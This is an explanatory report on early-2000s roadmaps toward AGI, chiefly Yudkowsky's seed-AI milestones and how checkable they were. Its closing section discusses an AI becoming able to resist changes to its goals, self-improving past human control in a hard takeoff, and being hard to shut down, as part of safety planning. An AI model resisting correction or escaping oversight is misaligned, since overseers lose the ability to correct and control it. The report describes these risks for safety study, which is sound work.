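# Early-2000s milestone roadmaps toward artificial general intelligence

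## What was a milestone roadmap, and who was asking for one in 2001?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can learn and act across a wide range of domains, unlike a program for a single task such as playing chess. A roadmap toward AGI is a set of intermediate achievements, or milestones, with some order and an end point. In the early 2000s, a handful of people tried to write such roadmaps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, listed steps toward a machine that would redesign itself. Peter Voss, an entrepreneur, chose a series of test domains. The mathematician Ben Goertzel took his stages from the psychology of child development, and the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed measuring progress with many short scripted episodes. Much of the early argument took place on public mailing lists, among engineers, futurists and a few people trying to build AGI.

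### What makes a milestone checkable

A milestone is useful only if somebody can tell whether the project has reached it. Its author has to specify an achievement and a test for it, and somebody has to be able to apply the test. "The program understands stories" describes an achievement but gives no test, so people can disagree about whether it has happened. "The program answers nine out of ten new questions about a children's story it has not seen before" is narrower, but anyone with the story and the questions can check it in an afternoon.

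Who can test whether a milestone has been reached depends on whether it concerns a system's behaviour or its internal workings. A behavioural milestone concerns what a system does. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, nobody needed to look inside the machine to know that it had won. An internal milestone concerns how a system works, such as a program forming the concept "three" for itself instead of looking it up in a table its programmers wrote. Two programs that used these different methods could give identical answers, and only someone with access to the code and the running system could tell them apart, which in a closed project means the builders.

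A system can reach a behavioural milestone by a narrow shortcut. Deep Blue reached its milestone with machinery that could only play chess, so its victory was poor evidence of progress toward a general mind. An internal milestone can rule out that sort of shortcut, but it is only as good as the theory of how minds work that it rests on, and in 2001 no such theory had much of a track record.

### A goal with no field around it

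Few professional researchers were looking for a list of this kind. Pei Wang writes in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online introduction he still maintains, that mainstream AI turned to domain-specific problems and special-purpose solutions in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because general-purpose systems had proved so difficult. He dates the return of calls for general-purpose systems to between roughly 2004 and 2007. Researchers who shared that aim started their own conference series in 2008 and a journal in 2009. Anyone writing a roadmap in 2001 therefore had no specialist journal to send it to and no agreed set of tests to use.

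The term "artificial general intelligence" was not in common use in 2001. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful AI, provisionally titled "Real AI". He thought that title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", which Goertzel did not love but liked better than the others. The obvious alternative, "Strong AI", already had a meaning in philosophy. It also implied that existing systems were "weak", which he thought needlessly rude to the people who had built them. Some years later he learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks.

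The new name was in print by August 2002, when *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) described a prototype "AGI" system. It was a chapter for the same book, which still had its "Real AI" title. Voss defined general intelligence as the domain-independent skills needed to acquire knowledge in a wide range of domains, or more briefly "the ability to learn anything". The posts of 2001 use other names for the goal, and this report uses the later term AGI for convenience.

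### The lists and the people

The largest meeting place was the Extropians mailing list, which began in 1991. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, a sympathetic but critical portrait, described its members as transhumanists, people who want to overcome human limits through technology, most of them also radical libertarians. They discussed life extension, nanotechnology, robots and the abolition of government. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, reported a repeated complaint that the list neglected practical matters, "what to do now". He offered a new list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, by which he meant the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence.

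A second offshoot, SL4, mattered more for the roadmaps. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", a level on Yudkowsky's scale ranking people by the most advanced technology they could contemplate comfortably. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, one early member remembers all kinds of wild ideas there, with AGI as "the big one". Yudkowsky ran SL4 as a moderated list. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" one, and said it was meant more for advanced topics than for rehearsing the basics. That made it a better place than the Extropians list for a long technical argument. Later that month, he and Goertzel had one there, under the heading *Seed AI milestones*, about what should count as a machine modifying itself.

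Three organisations were behind the main proposals on these lists. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky and others founded on 27 July 2000, aimed to build what he called a seed AI, an AI designed to understand and improve its own design. Goertzel had led Webmind, a company that closed in 2001, and he and some of his colleagues carried its ideas into a successor, Novamente. In December, Voss (2001) told the Extropians in *Adaptive Intelligence Inc* that he had started a company to develop and sell a general intelligence engine, "probably also the first". He was looking for partners, investors and programmers, who did not need experience in AI because the project covered "totally new territory". The firm soon became Adaptive A.I. Inc.

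### Jones's question and Molloy's answer

The plainest request for a roadmap came up incidentally, in a July 2001 argument about missile defence on the Extropians list. Spike Jones (2001) wanted the United States to deploy interceptors even if they were imperfect. He granted that a Singularity might make the approach obsolete, but nuclear war could wipe out AI, nanotechnology and the rest before any of them arrived. He wrote that mutual assured destruction would work until it failed, and "we might have the UIM by then, but we might not." The initials probably stand for "ultraintelligent machine", the statistician I. J. Good's term from 1965. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, quotes Good's definition of a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work.

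So Jones had a practical reason to ask how far off it was. He had never seen a timeline of the intermediate steps toward such a machine. He said any major project had one, and asked whether one existed for AI and whether there were milestones to look for.

J. R. Molloy (2001) first asked in return whether Jones had seen the intermediate steps for getting rid of mutual assured destruction. He then listed six things that "cyberneticists have already created or proven" machines can do: imitate any other machine; show curiosity and recognise themselves and their own kind; learn from their mistakes; be as "creative" and "purposive" as humans; reproduce in five different modes; and live indefinitely by repairing themselves. He had copied the list from Sam Lehman-Wilzig's article on the legal definition of AI in the December 1981 issue of *Futures*, which cited books dated from 1953 to 1974 for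 the six feats.

The list gives no indication of what to look for next. Every item was supposedly finished, most of them decades earlier, so accepting the list would mean concluding that nearly everything was done. Anders Sandberg (2001) joked the following morning that at this rate there would be human-equivalent machines in 1990, and that by 2000 they would be beyond our understanding. The items also have no order, so self-repair isn't presented as a step toward creativity, or the reverse. "Created or proven" covers both building a machine and proving that one is possible, but a mathematical argument that an automaton could reproduce itself is no evidence that anyone has a machine that does. The first feat, imitating any other machine, is a theoretical property of ordinary general-purpose computers (given enough memory and time), so it can't be used to tell an intelligent machine from an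 ordinary computer.

Jones ran into the missing tests without setting out to criticise. He thanked Molloy for the references and took up the third item, learning from mistakes. He remembered an early chess program that was given only the rules for moving the pieces and had to learn what each piece was worth. It was converging on sensible values when the experimenters decided to stop spending computer time on it. Jones was not sure that this fitted the definition of learning from mistakes "exactly", and he could not be, because Molloy's list did not define it. Molloy let the point go ("be that as it may") and answered, without naming any of the steps to the ultraintelligent machine, that they still seemed clearer than any military programme for replacing mutual assured destruction, and that the machine would be the last thing humans need ever build.

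### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky had sent a far more serious answer to the same list eighteen months before. He began it in June 1999, when he mentioned in *Re: EXTRO4: Timeline to 2020 Project* (Yudkowsky, 1999) that he was mapping an incremental path from the existing software industry to a transhuman AI. He added that a Singularitarian sees goals where a futurist sees possibilities. He posted the finished document, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), on 1 January 2000. It gave fourteen technological steps and a target date of 2010, or preferably 2005. He meant these dates as deadlines, not forecasts, because he feared that nanotechnological weapons would otherwise arrive first and might kill everyone.

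He built the sequence backwards from its end. He argued that a seed AI has to understand its own code, and that this requires a "self-optimizing compiler", an AI that reads and rewrites machine code as easily as source code. The compiler needs programs annotated with their own structure and purpose. No existing language handled such annotations well, so the work should begin with a new language, which he named Flare. Alongside Flare, he planned a line of open-source AI systems called Aicore, assembled from modules that each covered one domain, such as cash-flow analysis or program code. In the first Aicore, humans would connect the modules. By the third, at step eleven, the modules would learn their own connections. Step thirteen was Elisson, the seed AI itself, and step fourteen was "Transcendence".

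This plan was a roadmap by any reasonable standard. It had an order and an end point, and Yudkowsky was fairly careful about dependencies. He noted that Flare was not on the critical path at first, since the early Aicore could run in the existing language Python, and that a step such as thousand-processor chips would help but was not essential. However, the criteria for success got vaguer as the machine got closer to being intelligent. The opening steps were software releases, which are easy to verify. As a rough yardstick, the first Aicore was supposed to at least match Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that had produced results in fields from game-playing to chip design. The self-connecting modules of step eleven were an internal milestone, which a programmer with the source code could check. The most consequential step was the decision to run Elisson on a supercomputer, and the test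 for it was that the system showed "flashes of smartness" and improved enough to persuade its builders that it "can go all the way".

Many of the steps served purposes that had little to do with minds. Flare came early because it would be easier to explain than an AI and would give the new institute a success to point to. Cheaper software development was meant to draw companies in, so that an AI industry would do most of the work. Yudkowsky labelled all his development times "wild guesses". He hoped to release the first Flare within six months to a year, and did not expect the first Aicore to have a substantial user base in under four years. He thought scheduling anything beyond those two was "pointless and unrealistic".

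By the time Jones asked his question, Yudkowsky had largely withdrawn the plan. In a note at the top, he said much of it had become obsolete since the founding of the Singularity Institute. A better understanding of seed AI might let a small private team do the work, so he had dropped the open-source method, thought the AI industry might be unnecessary, and compressed the technological timeline into three stages. He kept the old strategy as a fallback. Jones may have missed the document or may not have thought it counted.

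### Steps for an organisation

In early 2001, the Institute instead had a plan for the organization itself. In January, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he had worked out how to build a seed AI on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. Samantha Atkins, a software engineer, asked "Where is the beef?" and requested the development, funding and staffing plans. In *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied that he had said he thought he knew how to do it, not that he had written it down. He then listed the steps in order. First, the Institute would receive tax-exempt status, and the design would become detailed enough for "highly intelligent engineers" to start on it. Next, the Institute would raise money and find the engineers. Finally, it would hire them and work would start.

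Most of these steps, such as the tax exemption and the number of employees, are easy to check. But the Institute could have completed all of them without getting any closer to a thinking machine, because the list stops where a roadmap for the machine would begin. *The Plan to Singularity* had a similar list, in which the Institute would grow in stages from a skeleton organisation costing at most $12,000 to one with $100 million or more. Yudkowsky expected the timing of each stage to depend more on available funding than on time or progress.

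Atkins (2001), replying the next day, saw that the two sorts of plan depend on each other. She suggested that while the Institute waited for its tax status, it could put the development steps in order and note which relied on which. The engineers would then have a head start, and the Institute would have some basis for estimating how much money and how many people it needed. This seems right, because a budget for an unspecified amount of work is hard to defend to a donor, even when the charity's paperwork is sound.

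In April, Adrian Tymes reminded the list that he had once offered to help implement part of the plan and that Yudkowsky had asked him to wait until the notes were ready. He considered detailed public notes, from which someone else could build the system, "a practical prerequisite" to building it at all. A subscriber posting as Arctic Fox (2001) quoted the argument and pointed Tymes to SL4. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Making HAL Your Pal*, answered that work on Flare could not start without at least one full-time person to run it, and that he was busy with the problem of making an AI friendly. In July, another subscriber proposed finishing the top-level design and then dividing the project into pieces small enough to code. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, doubted that a mind could be divided so neatly and expected that "the problem will expand as we try to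 solve it".

That is a real objection to early milestones, and he still held it in February 2002. When Harvey Newstrom asked for a list of design documents with a timeline, Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Re: AI:This is how we do it* that proper milestones would have to wait for a complete outline of the subsystems. But the objection applies mainly to internal milestones, which nobody can write without some idea of the internals. Atkins or Jones could have drawn up behavioural milestones without a design, by deciding what they would want to see a machine do. Yudkowsky (2001) instead listed mostly internal ones in *Milestones for GISAI*, a first list of steps for the machine itself, which he posted to SL4 on 5 August 2001, sixteen days after Molloy's reply to Jones.

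## What milestones did Yudkowsky set for a self-improving AI?

The title of the August 2001 post refers to "General Intelligence and Seed AI", or GISAI, a design document the length of a short book that the Singularity Institute released that May. Yudkowsky began by separating the milestones from Flare, the programming language that had come first in *The Plan to Singularity*. He still considered Flare necessary, but only as a tool, and wrote that the AI "doesn't take its shape from Flare". The old plan had started with software to release, but the new list started with parts of a mind working in isolation (milestone 1) and then working together to create "a single choreographed thought" (milestone 2).

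He did not name the parts, but *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a longer paper on the same approach, describes them most fully. It divides a mind into five layers, each built on the one below. The bottom layer is program code. The second is sensory modalities, the systems through which a mind perceives something. A young AI might perceive a simulated table of billiard balls instead of the visible world. The third layer is concepts, which the system abstracts from what it perceives, and the fourth is thoughts, which combine concepts to build or change a mental picture. The top layer is deliberation, the sequences of thoughts that solve problems. The August list covers the top three layers and calls concepts "symbols". By 2002 Yudkowsky was avoiding that word because AI researchers tended to take it to mean a label with nothing inside.

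### What choreography allows and forbids

A choreographed thought is one that the programmers choose in advance. They select and arrange its ready-made symbols, start it, and fix whatever breaks as it runs. The thought isn't spontaneous, but the machinery has to be real and general. Writing code for just that one thought produces what Yudkowsky called a "rigged demo", which doesn't count.

If the thought is to picture three billiard balls, the programmers may write the symbol "three billiard balls" by hand. They may also spend weeks on the component that turns symbols into pictures, until three balls appear in the system's workspace. But they must not write a routine that draws three balls. The picture on the screen would look the same either way. An inspector could tell which they had done by reading the code, or by swapping in a symbol for two billiard balls and seeing whether the picture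 changed to match.

The ban rests on the view that the higher layers of a mind cannot be flexible if programmers write them directly as code. *What is a codic cortex?*, a post from May 2000, contrasts Deep Blue with Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat. Deep Blue relied on brute-force search, whereas Kasparov, who has no built-in faculty for chess, used ordinary vision to form powerful concepts about the game.

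Yudkowsky later made the point with arithmetic. A processor adds two 32-bit numbers by applying a few rules to the individual bits. Researchers who did not know those rules might try to store every sum separately. Their table would need 2^64 entries, or about eighteen billion billion, one for each pair of numbers. They might then conclude that addition takes an endless supply of common-sense knowledge. The comparison explains why he would reject a working demonstration because of how its programmers had built it. It does not show that his five layers are the right ones, and he admitted that it was partly unfair, since it does not prove that real AI projects failed for lack of such rules.

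### From three billiard balls to "number"

After milestone 2, the list splits into track 3 for symbols, track 4 for thoughts and track 5 for deliberation. The symbol track is the longest, and most of it involves billiard balls.

In step 3a, the programmers write several symbols by hand, such as "three billiard balls". To check whether a scene contains three balls, the system recalls a group of three and pairs each ball in it with a different ball in the scene. If no balls are left over in either group, the scene contains three. This method needs no counting, and mathematicians define sets of equal size in the same way. Yudkowsky wanted the system to be able to use the symbol to recognise three balls, call up an example of three balls, and apply the symbol to a picture, presumably by changing the picture until it shows three.

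This is a slow way to detect three balls, and a programmer could write a much faster one in a line or two of code. The slow method's advantage appears in step 3b, where the programmers extend the symbols to cases like "three sets of four billiard balls", to more than one sense, and to other ways of perceiving quantity, such as counting. A built-in ball counter would fail on three *sets* unless its author had also made it count groups. As Yudkowsky pointed out in 2002, somebody would then have to extend it again for events, again for the system's own thoughts, and so on indefinitely.

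The pairing procedure works for all of these, and small changes to it produce new concepts. "Five" becomes "five or more" if the system allows leftover balls in the scene, and "five or fewer" if it allows leftovers in the remembered group instead. The 2002 paper mistakenly swaps these two. In step 3c, once "three" and "four" work, the programmers write a symbol for "number" itself.

Up to this point the system has formed no symbols of its own. In the next four steps, it has to form some that the programmers had previously supplied. In 3d1, the programmers delete the symbol for "three" and get the system to form "three billiard balls" as a choreographed exercise. In 3d2, they try for the same result without choreography, deleting the symbol and placing the system in a simulated world where forming it is "obvious and useful". The system then has to form "three billiard balls" followed by the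 more abstract "three", with choreography in 3d3 and without it in 3d4. The track ends at 3e, when the system forms "number" for itself.

Yudkowsky explained in 2002 that a hand-made symbol should be deleted after it works because hand-made concepts are temporary scaffolding. They let the rest of the system run before it can learn, but the system may be unable to take them apart and alter them, a defect he called opacity. It will also lack the related concepts it would have picked up while learning them, which he called isolation. For example, a system that has "triangle" but not "pyramid" is less likely to imagine a triangular light bulb. He therefore wanted learned concepts to replace the hand-made ones as early as possible.

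### How to tell that a symbol has formed

The August post has no test for whether the system has formed a symbol. The 2002 paper has one, which uses five balls instead of three. The system faces a series of "gates". At each gate it sees four arrangements of balls and chooses one by moving its own ball against a button, and a signal shows whether the choice was right. The right arrangement is always the one with five balls, whatever their size, position or movement. The system passes if it makes ten correct first choices in a row. By guessing, it would pass about once in 1,048,576 (4^10) attempts. With only two options per gate, it would pass about once in 1,024, and Yudkowsky suggested using twenty or more gates if the system thought fast enough to succeed by chance.

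Even a perfect score might not mean that the system had the concept of five. Yudkowsky noted that if it needs about the same time to process each ball, it could learn to pick whatever takes 20 milliseconds to process. Psychologists had already run into a similar problem when an experiment that seemed to show infants responding to number turned out to show them responding to the total length of the objects' outlines. So the designer of the gates has to keep ruling out false solutions until "five" is the simplest rule that works.

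Yudkowsky also expected the system to need easier lessons first: that objects don't vanish, that one peg cannot fill two holes, and that a complete match leaves nothing over. In one exercise, it would have to divide nine pegs among three rooms containing four, three and two holes, and would find out only afterwards whether the pegs fitted. He conceded that teaching one small number this way would take a great deal of programmers' time.

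He planned no such lesson for "number", the end of the track. The 2002 paper omits it for lack of space, apart from a suggestion by Carl Feynman, who had discussed the ideas with him. The suggestion uses the relation "pairs off exactly with", which works in both directions. If group A pairs off with group B, and B with C, then A also pairs off with C. The relation therefore sorts all groups into separate classes, one containing every group of two, another every group of three, and so on. These classes are the natural numbers. Yudkowsky at first thought that letting a system detect such classes sounded like cheating, but he later decided that a general intelligence ought to notice them. He may be right, but the suggestion, though promising, doesn't provide a method for teaching number, the hardest step on the track.

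### From templates to trains of thought

The thought track begins at 4a, where the system has several fixed templates with blanks to fill. Yudkowsky wrote these in the form "a b X d Y f", where X and Y can each be any of several ready-made symbols. If each blank can take any of ten symbols, one template gives a hundred thoughts. At 4b the system has enough templates to assemble something like a plan or a description, at the level of "See Spot run". At 4c it no longer needs large templates, because local rules let it combine symbols as freely as a speaker combines words.

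Deliberation determines which thoughts occur and when. At milestone 5a, the programmers arrange for one particular picture to trigger one particular thought. For example, the sight of three balls makes the system select a template, fill in the blanks and "fire" the thought, which changes the picture. At 5b, they arrange a whole sequence of such thoughts. At 5c, the system produces real sequences, in which each new picture can trigger a thought nobody planned, although the thoughts may still come from templates.

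Each track can advance while the others stay at their first step. Thoughts need only the hand-written symbols of 3a, and deliberation needs only the templates of 4a. A system could therefore have trains of thought even if the programmers had written every symbol and sentence pattern.

### Seventy-two states

Yudkowsky described a system's progress by listing the step it had reached on each track. For example, 5c+4a+3b means real trains of thought, simple templates, and hand-written symbols that extend to sets of sets. If the steps on each track follow a fixed order, with eight for symbols, three for thoughts and three for deliberation, there are 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 possible states. A project that has begun all three tracks starts at 5a+4a+3a and needs eleven steps to reach 5c+4c+3e.

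The states form a partial order, meaning that some pairs cannot be ranked. One state is ahead of another if it is at least as far along on every track and further along on at least one, so 5c+4b+3b is ahead of 5c+4a+3b. Neither 5c+4c+3c nor 5c+4b+3d2 is ahead of the other, because a system at the first combines its symbols more freely, while a system at the second has formed a symbol for itself.

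If two projects had been placed at random among these states, the list would more often than not have failed to show which was ahead. The three chains combine into 72 states, which form 2,556 pairs of different states. A chain of *n* steps gives *n*(*n* + 1)/2 ways to pick a step together with one at or beyond it, so the three chains give 36 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 ordered pairs of states. Removing the 72 that pair a state with itself leaves 1,224 pairs in which one state is ahead. In the other 1,332 pairs, slightly more than half of the 2,556, neither state is ahead.

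The steps in the symbol track also don't quite form a strict sequence. Step 3d2 is the unscripted formation of "three billiard balls", and 3d3 is the choreographed formation of "three billiard balls" and then "three". Neither obviously requires the other, so treating them as successive steps keeps the arithmetic simple but slightly overstates how ordered they are.

All of Yudkowsky's predictions assume that deliberation has reached 5c, so they fall within a single layer of 24 states, and he made none for the other 48.

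| Symbols (with deliberation at 5c) | 4a: a few templates | 4b: enough templates for simple plans | 4c: free combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a: hand-written "three billiard balls" | | | |
| 3b: hand-written sets of sets, counting | can learn tic-tac-toe (optimistic guess) | thoughts replace program code in many places | |
| 3c: hand-written "number" | | thoughts "a little intelligent" and adaptive | "serious intelligence and occasional creativity" |
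| 3d1: forms "three billiard balls", choreographed | | | |
| 3d2: forms it unscripted | | can learn tic-tac-toe (cautious guess) | |
| 3d3: forms "three billiard balls", then "three", choreographed | | | |
| 3d4: forms both unscripted | | | |
| 3e: forms "number" | | | next phase: more intelligence, and a move into machine code |

The two guesses about tic-tac-toe don't fit well with Yudkowsky's other predictions. On the optimistic guess, the system can learn the game three steps from the start. On the cautious one, it must first form "three billiard balls" unaided, which happens at step seven. Yet he predicted serious intelligence and occasional creativity after six steps, when the programmers have still written every symbol. If the cautious guess is right, a machine could be occasionally creative and still unable to learn tic-tac-toe. Yudkowsky probably did not intend this. He presented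 the tic-tac-toe levels as a guess, and the predictions read more like quick impressions than something he had worked out systematically.

He also expected the tracks to finish in the reverse of the order he had listed them: "5c before 4c, 4c before 3c". He called 3e "extremely difficult". A project taking one step at a time could cross the grid by 11!/(7! × 2! × 2!) = 1,980 routes, and only 15 of them fit this forecast. On those routes, deliberation finishes first and thoughts second, and the symbol track gets no further than 3b in the meantime. The move to 3b comes after the other two tracks have finished in three of the routes, and earlier in the other twelve. None of the 15 passes through the cautious tic-tac-toe state or through 5c+4b+3c, where thoughts become a little intelligent, because both states include "number" before thoughts have reached 4c. By his own forecast, then, two of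 his six predictions were about states that a project would probably never be in.

He gave no reason in the post for the reversed order, but the 2002 paper suggests one. Evolution built the human mind from the bottom up, with rich perception and concepts long before deliberation. Yudkowsky thought a designer could instead start with crude versions of all the parts, designed to fit together, then improve each one. Deliberation can then run early on borrowed templates and symbols. Borrowing doesn't work for the symbol track, because its later steps are the learning itself.

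### What an outsider could check

Most of the milestones on the list are internal, in that they depend on how the system produces its behavior. To confirm the choreographed thought, someone has to check that nobody wrote special-case code for it. Steps 3a to 3c are hand-written by definition, so a visitor who watched the system pick out three sets of four balls would learn only that the programmers had written code for the task. Real trains of thought (5c) differ from choreographed ones (5b) in that nobody planned them, which a visitor could not see either.

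The unscripted steps, 3d2, 3d4 and 3e, are closer to behavioural milestones. With something like the ten gates, a visitor could watch a system fail at a rule one day and master it the next. But the visitor would need access to the system's memory to confirm that the programmers had deleted the old symbol and that nothing equivalent remained elsewhere.

Learning tic-tac-toe is the only achievement on the grid that an outsider would recognise. Playing it well is no evidence of thought, because the game has only a few thousand positions and a short program can play it perfectly. But Yudkowsky predicted that programmers could *teach* the system to play, so a sceptic would want to do the teaching, preferably with a variant of the game that the builders had not seen.

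The steps also assume Yudkowsky's design. In a neural network, the concept "three" may be spread over many connections, with no separate item for a programmer to delete, so 3d1 has no clear meaning. A rival system that learned tic-tac-toe in another way would have no triple. The list could have guided any team Yudkowsky had, but it could not have been used to compare his project with Voss's or Goertzel's.

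Yudkowsky acknowledged that the list omitted memory, the senses, and how the system would keep facts, suppositions and goals apart, along with "quite a few things" that had to happen before milestones 1 and 2. Some of these are important. The first symbol on the track, for example, works by retrieving a remembered group of billiard balls, so it needs both memory and a sense for perceiving the balls.

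Yudkowsky also assumed that a process like Lenat's program Eurisko would run in the background throughout, improving its own rules of thumb. He wrote that later AI projects had barely reused Eurisko's design, and guessed that this was because its source code was closed and it was too complex to build in an afternoon. Building such a process would therefore have been a substantial project in itself, although he treated it as a background condition in the list.

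### A general intelligence that does nothing interesting

In January 2002 a subscriber called Reason asked on the Extropians list what steps came between tools such as Flare and a working but very crude general intelligence. Reason had found little written about the gap and assumed that nobody really knew. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: rambling question on AI*, replied that a crude general intelligence was itself an intermediate step, if "crude" meant that the modules were communicating with each other "but the overall system doesn't do anything interesting".

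This is close to milestone 2, where the parts cooperate to produce one prearranged thought. It would be a considerable feat of engineering with almost no visible results. Even on the optimistic guess, the first recognisable result, tic-tac-toe, comes only after the project has moved to the three tracks and taken several more steps.

Reason also asked what an AI company could sell within six months, since an investor would want revenue by then. Yudkowsky answered, "a toy program that is totally off the development path to general AI". He argued that a team wanting a useful application early would have to build something less than a general intelligence, and build it differently, so only part of the work would carry over. He feared getting bogged down, and thought an investor with voting control might also insist on simplifying the design to release it sooner. He said this was one of the largest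 reasons, perhaps the largest, for making the Singularity Institute a nonprofit, which could take intermediate applications "whenever they show up". He acknowledged that Voss and Goertzel might have different goals and therefore different plans.

The 2002 paper contains a more general version of the argument. Evolution can't assemble a complex organ unless each new part is an advantage when it appears, whereas a human designer can prepare several parts that are useful only together. An investor who wants a product every six months puts the designer under a similar restriction. This seems a good reason not to demand a product at every step, but a weaker reason to go without evidence. A project with the wrong theory could also have modules that exchange data and do nothing interesting, and for years outsiders couldn't tell it apart from a project with the right one.

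Yudkowsky wrote that putting virtual pegs in virtual holes is not impressive in itself, but that if the system later used what it had learned to solve hard problems, the pegs would, in retrospect, "have been" an impressive result. By that standard, nobody can tell whether an early milestone mattered until the system reaches much later ones, but a donor deciding whether to fund the next year's work needs to know sooner.

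### The designs behind the list

By August 2001 Yudkowsky had been writing seed AI designs for about three years. Yudkowsky (1998) called *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* a "fairly massive tome", about half finished at 210 kilobytes, and gave it the alternative title "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". In May 2000 he replaced it with *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky, 2000), where he wrote that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived", though he added that what he had published was only the beginning. He published GISAI a year later and the milestones less than three months after that.

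Even after the August list, Yudkowsky told Newstrom in February 2002 that proper milestones would have to wait. He then had about 250 kilobytes of private design notes and still meant to walk through some example thoughts on paper. He left the main software modules for later because he wanted to outline them with a programming team that did not yet exist.

*Levels of Organization* kept much of the thinking behind the list. It still separates concepts, thoughts and deliberation into layers, uses the simulated billiard balls, and has the system recognise a number by pairing off objects. It drops the numbered steps and the triples. Its stages describe the system's overall capability and its progress in improving itself.

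The paper also defines four grades of binding, or fit, between a system's internal model and the world. In billiards, for example, a model with a sensory binding corresponds to where the balls are. Yudkowsky warned that this is easy to abuse, because the correspondence may lie mostly in the observer's mind. With a predictive binding, the system can correctly predict where the balls will roll. With a decisive binding, it predicts the results of several available shots and picks the best. With a manipulative binding, it starts from the result it wants and invents a shot to produce it. A separate scale runs from variables with a few possible values, through continuous quantities, to whole patterns of values. The two scales together make another partly ordered grid, of 4 × 3 = 12 cells.

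These grades would have made better milestones for an outsider than most of the August list, because anyone can check a prediction or a shot without seeing the code, and the grades apply to systems of any design. But Yudkowsky used them to explain what intelligence does. He did not set a schedule for them or say what a system should be able to do at each level.

*Levels of organization in general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) came out as a printed chapter five years after the 2002 version. There, Yudkowsky had called the paper "far too short" and said its account of intelligence was descriptive, not constructive. It set out the parts of a mind and how they relate, without specifying how to build them. He saw two ways to test the theory: checking it against evidence from psychology and neuroscience, and building a mind. He intended to build one "as soon as my host organization finds funding".

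## When would the system start changing itself, and what had to be ready by then?

Yudkowsky divided the project into three stages, according to how the system changes itself. The last state on his grid, 5c+4c+3e, completed only the first stage.

In stage I, the team is still working toward general intelligence, and the system modifies itself through a Eurisko-like background process, without deliberate thought about its design. In stage II, the system uses its general intelligence to understand and revise its own design. The stage ends when it "drops" from Flare into machine code it has written itself. Stage III raises its skills, especially its design skills, to human level, or adds computing power, until the Singularity arrives.

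The system changes itself from the start, and the intelligence behind those changes develops over time. Stages I and II overlap because the system begins to revise itself deliberately before its ability to deliberate is complete. Yudkowsky expected stage III to go fastest, even if it took more human effort in total, because the work would be more like teaching than programming. The team would answer the AI's questions and bring its understanding of design, cognition and "philosophy" up to human standards.

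### Deadlines for safety

Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI, his term for one whose goals are and remain good for people. The August post ties the deadlines for this to the AI's own progress. The system must be "structurally complete" with respect to Friendliness by the time it drops into machine code or shows significant creativity in modelling itself, and ideally much sooner, during stage I. The team should have finished the work on Friendliness by the start of a hard takeoff, the runaway self-improvement that he expected to end in superhuman intelligence. If it has not, it must at least have given the system the goal of slowing down while the programmers catch up, which he called controlled ascent. It should also have built an automatic brake, where one applies, and if at all possible the full structure for reasoning about Friendliness.

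The idea of structure comes from *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly book-length work that the Singularity Institute had released seven weeks earlier. Yudkowsky distinguished between an AI that makes a certain decision correctly, one that can learn to make such decisions, and one whose structure makes it want to learn. Suppose a programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects the spelling. An AI with the right structure would model the intention behind her keystrokes and treat what she types as evidence of what she means. When she later corrects a mistake in her thinking, it can learn that her judgements are fallible too. A fairly early AI could have this structure while knowing almost nothing about ethics, so Yudkowsky thought a team could finish the structure in stage I.

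He tied each part of the structure to the ability that makes it necessary. By the time the AI can resist a change to its goals, it has to regard those goals as possibly mistaken and the programmers' statements as evidence about the right ones. Before it can have a philosophical crisis, it needs the idea that its goal system's architecture might also be wrong. Once it has any real general intelligence, it needs a well-understood model of the principles behind its programmers' moral judgements. This looks stricter than the August post, where the firm deadline comes only at the end of stage II.

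For companies that seriously expected to build a superhuman AI, he recommended adding each part one step before it became necessary. A nonprofit could work two or more steps ahead. Either rule depends on predicting the next step, which is difficult when that step happens inside the AI. An AI might be able to resist a change to its goals long before it tried to, so the programmers would have to infer the ability from its design.

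In February 2002, Yudkowsky guessed that 80% of the effort in building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10% into self-improvement and 10% into Friendliness, the safety work. Although the safety work was a small share of the total, it was the part that had to be ready by the time the system started changing itself.

### When a hard takeoff might begin

Yudkowsky defined a hard takeoff as self-improvement that needs no significant further human input and does not halt until the AI is well past human intelligence. He stressed that the term does not refer to whatever happens when the AI first modifies its code or completes stage II. The definition doesn't specify a speed, so an AI that took five years to get there without help would qualify, although *Creating Friendly AI* associates a hard takeoff with "weeks or hours".

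His estimate of when it would begin depended on what the estimate was for. For a cautious forecast, he thought one should assume that humanlike intelligence comes in stage III and only after a great deal of work. For safety planning, he thought one should assume that a hard takeoff could begin in stage II or even stage I. His best guess was that it would come after the AI had a humanlike kind of intelligence but well before the AI matched a human overall.

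The gap between the first two assumptions comes from two meanings of "conservative", which Yudkowsky illustrated with estimates for a toll bridge. A conservative revenue forecaster assumes half the expected traffic, while a conservative engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, a conservative futurist assumes that an AI improves slowly, with human help, and that people can shut it down, while a conservative designer assumes that it changes quickly, without supervision, and has to be safe the first time. Unlike the bridge engineer, Yudkowsky believed that his extreme case was also the most likely.

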